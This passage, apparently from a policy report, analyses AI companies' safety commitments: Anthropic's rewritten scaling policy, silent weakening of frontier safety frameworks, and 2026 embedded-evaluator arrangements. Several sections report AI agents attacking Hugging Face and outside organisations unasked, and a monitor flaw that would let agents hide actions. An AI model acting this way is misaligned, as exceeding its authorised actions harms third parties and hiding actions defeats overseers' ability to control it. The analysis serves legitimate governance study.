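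On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for the Gemini models, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and before the model left its preview stage. Experts told TechCrunch that the card contained too little about safety to show whether Google was keeping its promises.

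In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

The critics have a stronger case under the White House commitments than under the Seoul ones. In Seoul, Google promised to be open about how it carried out its commitments, but it did not promise to publish a report on the day it released each model. The White House promise covered public releases, and the public was already using Gemini 2.5 Pro when Google called it experimental. If a company can delay its report by calling a model experimental, the public may not get the report until after the time when a warning would have been most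 useful. Google did publish a report, however, so it is fairer to say that it kept the promise late and with little detail than that it ignored the promise.

### Precise promises that nobody can check

OpenAI's promise included an exact figure, but this did little to help outsiders check it, because they could not see how much computing power the company had or who was using it. Google's promise was less exact, but anyone could look for the report on the day of the release. The remaining dispute was over what counts as a release and how much the report had to contain. The promise to protect children is worse than either, because a company would almost certainly do something that fits the description. The Seoul promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check, because it required a visible act by a deadline.

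Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. They also suggest requiring each company to report publicly, for example after six months, on what it had done and whether the promise had changed its conduct. For OpenAI's 20% promise, the report would need to include the total computing power the company had secured by July 2023, how much of it each safety project had used, and which of those projects were already under way before the promise. An outside auditor would then have to check the figures against the company's records. Embedded evaluators, the independent assessors that companies pledged in September 2026 to admit, might have that kind of access.

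## What happens to a promise when keeping it becomes costly?

When a voluntary commitment becomes too hard to keep, a company rarely has to break it, because it can rewrite it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the industry's best-known commitment, its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the promise in September 2023, when it became the first developer to publish a safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy, if a model could do something sufficiently dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" if those safeguards weren't ready in time, and it could also delay releasing new models.

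Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, described the company's measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause perhaps their most notable aspect. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

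Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It moved the most demanding measures into its recommendations, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

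In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay, in two cases, a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it has contained the risk as well as they have. Anthropic decides whether either case applies, and it warned that it would often lack the information to know.

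Anthropic promised two kinds of document in place of the general pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and explain why it went ahead with them. An outsider must review a report only if it covers one of those extremely capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge it.

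### Reasons and replies

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies were too inconclusive to convince others that the risk was high. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might also be more than any single company could achieve, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

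Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators.

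The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that the old policy distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He therefore saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable. He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

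Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, disliked the new version at first and came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow, and they valued the Risk Reports. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway would cause much less alarm. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

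They also argued from Anthropic's own premises that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should have been pushing harder for binding rules. Similarly, a commenter on Karnofsky's post had expected the broken commitment and was less troubled by it than by what looked like a refusal to take responsibility for getting regulation passed. Anthropic partly answered this objection in June 2026, when it called for the government to have the power to block dangerous deployments, but under the draft bill it later shared with Congress, that power might seldom have been used.

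### Could Anthropic have kept the promise alone?

Anthropic's record is evidence that a company can keep a safety promise its rivals don't share. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it later described the costs as reasonable. Karnofsky believes that without the policy Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to being tricked into helping with chemical or biological weapons. He is an insider defending a policy he helped design, but he can name the engineering work that the promise led to, and he admits he isn't sure it deserved so much effort.

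The higher levels would have been far more burdensome to meet. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed attackers in time, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. The main change was that Anthropic might soon have to pause or severely restrict development to keep its promise. Matching promises were already lacking in September 2023, when no other developer had a framework, and Karnofsky also wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

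His argument is really that Anthropic shouldn't pause alone, not that it can't. He expects some rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity and politicians to dismiss Anthropic as alarmist. This is plausible, and competition can make delay too expensive even for a careful firm, as in the earlier signalling example. But the argument assumes that AI is safer with Anthropic among the leaders, which the company has strong commercial reasons to believe. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals did not, had "not yet arisen".

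The old policy already allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. The threat from careless rivals therefore explains why Anthropic would want an exception, but not why it needed to remove the rule.

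Karnofsky answers that using the exception at the last moment would have taught other companies to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that it would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own models added little risk. Both points have some force. They also expose a weakness in the promise that a larger penalty would make worse. Anthropic itself judged whether the condition for a pause had been met, so the more it stood to lose from a pause, the more reason it had to decide that the condition hadn't been met. An outside judge could reduce that temptation without removing the pause. Anthropic replied that no well-established organisations do this kind of review, and that it was running pilots.

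Anthropic could have kept other promises without its rivals' cooperation. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing or spending for the goals in the Roadmap, and a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would stop Anthropic from competing, so the collective action argument doesn't explain why it left them out.

### Counting the changes a company doesn't mention

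Anthropic publicised the end of its pause commitment, but a new version of a framework may contain dozens of smaller changes. *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measures how many of these changes readers could discover from the company's own account of the revision. Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven had issued more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu compared 12 of these pairs promise by promise. This produced 710 entries, each recording either what happened to an old promise in the new version or the addition of a new one.

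A change counted as material if it altered what the promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu classed a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's account would learn that this promise had changed and in which direction. The change was partially announced if the account mentioned the promise or its general subject but not the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, reported "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework, which was a partial announcement because readers couldn't tell that reviews would now be due every twelve months instead of every six.

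The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number left silent, there are two versions of the rate:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts every change that was not fully announced, is 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only changes that were not announced at all, is 27 of 86, or 31%. The following table gives both rates for every revision that Zhu traced and for which the company had published an account.

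| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
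| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs all belong to xAI. It published no account of any of its revisions, so it has no rate. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall strict rate from 64% to 71%.

Even long explanations left out some changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, the longest of the eight. In it, Anthropic explained why it had given up the unilateral pause, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its promises about security audits now appeared only in a separate compliance document. Rivals' behaviour is a poor explanation for dropping the list, since keeping one would hardly slow a company down.

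Anthropic had also weakened the original pause commitment before 2026. In October 2024 it replaced the 2023 sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if required safeguards weren't ready. In its summary, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That had some basis, because version 2.2 still included a promise to pause training if the security for a powerful model was inadequate. But Zhu found that the summary didn't mention that the best-known sentence had been replaced.

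A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, solves much of this problem, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic published one for five of its eight revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu traced the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, while the two written summaries omitted two under the strict rule. Written accounts were no more complete after January 2026, when California began requiring developers to justify material changes. Under the same rule, they omitted 67% of material changes in the five later revisions, compared with 60% in the three earlier ones.

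### Why are weaker promises harder to spot?

Companies weakened existing promises much more often than they strengthened them. Of 306 material changes to existing promises across the 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. The 230 include 54 changes that weakened a promise in one respect and strengthened it in another. Counting the 173 new promises as changes too would lower the weakened share to about 48%. Many frameworks therefore grew even as companies weakened the promises already in them.

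Under the strict rule, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a specialised organisation, people know their own part of the work and nobody sees how all the departures from the rules add up. Staff revising a safety framework would therefore describe the changes they had planned and overlook the rest, but there would be no particular reason for them to overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings.

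Decoupling does predict such a pattern. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures that outsiders expect to see, then keep them separate from their daily work. Nils Brunsson later described a related gap between talk, decisions and action as organised hypocrisy. A company that wants its framework to reassure outsiders has more reason to point out a stronger promise than a weaker one. For this reason, Zhu thinks silence about weakened promises favours decoupling, although the habit of describing changes by theme fits structural secrecy well.

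The evidence for decoupling is fairly weak. Under the lenient rule the gap nearly disappears, with companies leaving out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they weakened a promise, they more often mentioned its subject without making clear whether it had become weaker or stronger. The comparison also included only 54 strengthenings, with as few as two from some revisions.

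Meyer and Rowan use "decoupling" to mean a gap between what an organisation displays and what it does. *Silent Revision* instead compares two things that companies display, a framework and an account of its changes. It can't show whether Anthropic stopped auditing its security or whether any company tests its models less than before. Zhu makes no claim about intent either, since the people who write these accounts may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on.

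No second person independently made the judgements behind these figures. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputed cases, while language models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. All the models were versions of Claude, so Anthropic's models were assessing Anthropic's promises as well as its competitors'. In a test on 50 entries, two other Claude models agreed well with the final codes on whether a change was material, but scored about 0.6 on whether it was announced, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

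Most of the disagreement concerned vague announcements. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate, which counts only changes that companies left out entirely, fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate, which also counts changes that readers couldn't fully identify, fell only from 67% to 64%, which makes it much more reliable. Nobody has measured these rates for safety documents in other industries, so it isn't clear whether AI companies are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

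### Looser terms across the industry

Other researchers had noticed the weakening before anyone measured it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, compared old and new versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. It found that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", and that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from backsliding.

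*Silent Revision* gives examples from both companies. In August 2025 xAI weakened a promise to have outside experts test its safeguards. In June 2026 it also removed a rule that a model could be released only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The limit was generous, but outsiders could have checked it. Under the new wording, xAI judges whether each risk is "acceptable".

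Until September 2025, Google DeepMind defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for instance to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. It then changed this to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Revisions don't always loosen the terms, and the next one, in April 2026, strengthened ten existing promises and weakened six. But under the strict rule, all six weakenings were silent, compared with two of the ten strengthenings.

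Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision also let the company consider how much risk its model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If each company may relax its safeguards when a rival has done so, the least careful company can lead the others to weaken theirs.

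In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", Axios reported. They said all four had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Changes to the companies' frameworks partly support this charge, though the promises differed. Meta, for example, had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. In April 2026 it changed this to releasing the model with safeguards that reduce the risk, and disclosed the change in its list of revisions.

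The index also graded the companies on 37 indicators, so a weaker promise didn't necessarily mean a lower rank. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Axios quoted a response from only one company, Mistral, which wasn't one of the four. Mistral said the method penalised developers of open models, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, claimed the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies, but gave no example of a company restoring a promise.

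Anthropic had already addressed the charge in February, when it wrote that it was restructuring its policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it didn't change the rule after failing to meet it. But it withdrew its promise to pause when it could see that it might soon have to stop, which is when such a promise is most useful to outsiders.

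## What did companies do after their leaders called for a slower pace?

An executive may call for a slower pace while speeding up his own work, as Elon Musk did in 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months, according to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). The pause would have applied to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed the institute's letter, which came out on 22 March. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, and he announced it in July. Its first model, Grok, appeared in November, after the six months had passed, and it scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Musk therefore didn't strictly break the letter's terms, but he used the proposed pause to build a competitor.

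In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that the 2023 proposal "made little sense" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. He compared trying to fix the dangers of the weak models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

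The following table sets out what people at the companies said in the second half of 2026, and what the companies did.

| Date | Words | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees ask the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI; OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly endorse their letter | OpenAI pauses model training after its agents attack Hugging Face, and admits two outside researchers for a three-week pilot |
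| August | | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises embedded evaluators; Altman promises to match him | |
| 18 September | | Anthropic hires Accenture to evaluate its models |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 25 September | | OpenAI has by now paused most work on its most capable models that involves tools |
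| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | |
| 15 October | | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed pretraining a model | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 16 November | | OpenAI announces agreements with four evaluators |
| 18 November | | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI | Anthropic discloses a 14-day bar on new models helping to build their successors, and puts the pretraining delay at six weeks or more |

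### Who called for a slowdown, and who didn't

The signatories of the July letter asked very little of the companies, which could endorse it without slowing anything because it called for the means to slow down later. More than 1,100 AI workers signed it, according to a Bloomberg headline listed by The AI Daily Brief (2026), which also lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague.

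Amodei's September essay marked a bigger change. Puel noted in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026) that in January Amodei had considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, hacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

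Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that this lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. Amodei had also written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so Anthropic could keep releasing models without contradicting him.

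Other executives supported Dario Amodei within hours. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026), but his post didn't commit xAI to anything. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

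In mid-September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, but he mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of entities to control oversight. President Trump refused to slow down at all, telling people that "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump supported outside evaluation. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The one-page accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding",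 but no law enforces it. It also calls for much less than Altman had promised, because an auditor can examine a company without working inside it or seeing what its employees see.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Amodei promised that the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and the same sort of permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. On X he described the access as "permanent", according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). He said Anthropic's own publications were not enough because, although they ran to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by Ball in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

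Six days later, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models and try to make them misbehave. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. On the same day, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Even a consultancy paid a fixed fee has some reason to avoid upsetting a client that might renew its contract.

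On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR takes no money from AI companies, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to cut material in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can say so publicly without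 revealing what was removed.

Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the independent evaluators embedded at the company as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company withholds architectural details for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when they really matter. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, a restriction also meant to limit leaks.

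These terms are close to what Amodei promised. The main gap is access to the architecture. He had said that evaluators would help assess how Anthropic trains its models, and some training problems may be hard to understand without knowing the architecture. Other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. thezvi concluded that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either Anthropic or OpenAI, though that is a fairer description of OpenAI.

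### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic because Apollo published the terms. The terms appear in thezvi, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

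| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's promise | Four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves employees in advance; if others approach Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
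| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training has encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

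METR's assignment at OpenAI is much narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can set its own priorities within that run and see OpenAI's monitoring records and the model at different stages of training. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring, but they haven't settled its scope.

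Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan a further eight weeks or so of work in early 2027, with broader access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix problems. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but it resembles technical consulting more than outside scrutiny.

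These terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. thezvi also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had listed that check first among the evaluators' tasks.

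OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. In its announcement, OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements probably satisfy the accord, but thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much more demanding pledge.

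OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August it hosted one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They could examine its internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The company received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't disclose its redactions on their own. Apollo has negotiated better publication terms, so OpenAI has become more open in that respect.

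### The dismissal of three researchers

By mid-October, OpenAI was still negotiating with the evaluators and had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the researchers had broken company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

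Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who tells an evaluator something a manager wanted to keep inside the company may be both breaking a confidentiality rule and helping the evaluation. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified without knowing what the three employees shared and what the rules allowed.

Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He had an obvious grievance, and nobody has confirmed how widespread the fear is. But if many employees are afraid, evaluators will learn less from interviews, even with staff OpenAI has approved. At Anthropic, the instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues should make such conversations safer.

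### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day bar

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for laws to slow development down. These laws would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. He presented several of Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following these rules voluntarily.

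Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no specific security incident had led to the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic is also withholding general release of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

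Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors. In the filing for its share sale on 26 October, it said it had "recently" chosen to postpone pretraining a model for more than a month to protect it better against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scathing about the essay, cites this disclosure from the filing's section on business risks. In the same section, Anthropic warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so the filing is much better evidence than the essay that the delay is real.

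Outsiders still can't tell how much Anthropic gave up, and Anthropic decides when the security work is finished. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, so many funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of Amodei's plans. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors didn't consider the delay expensive.

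The 14-day bar applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security work. The delay is meant to give people time to study a model before it is used to build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

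How much the bar restrains Anthropic depends on how soon it would otherwise have started using a new model, and on what it counts as safety research. For example, using a new model to make training more stable might prevent dangerous errors but also help produce a more powerful model. METR's team may be able to check how Anthropic classifies such work if it has access to records of how employees use each model.

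### Releases, spending and speed

Companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a website hostile to Amodei's proposals. Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay weeks earlier. Neither man had promised to stop releasing models, but Google's schedule is hard to describe as restraint.

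Large technology companies were already planning to spend more before the September calls. In July Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Tom's Hardware had earlier put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025. The companies' 2027 budgets will be better evidence of whether the calls affected investment.

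The best measurement of speed comes from METR, which reported on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had in the two years to October 2025. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Anthropic had given them about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let them interview employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

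That figure is uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose safety framework treats a model that could produce two years of progress in one as a possible reason to delay. However, METR's team had some internal disagreements, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain its estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions by saying that a full explanation would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

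The report doesn't show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's call, because most of the year that METR studied had passed before he published his September essay, and the pretraining delay came too late to affect the results. If METR repeats the study in late 2027, it could directly test whether Anthropic has slowed down.

### Did incidents cause both the words and the acts?

OpenAI paused training before either Amodei or Altman made his September promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause. He also told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Both remarks were public by 30 July. The breach seems to have both caused the pause and changed how Altman talked about the pace of development. OpenAI's pause over Astra also came before September.

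Anthropic took similar steps. After finding that its models had breached outside organisations during tests, it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August, 12 days before Amodei's essay.

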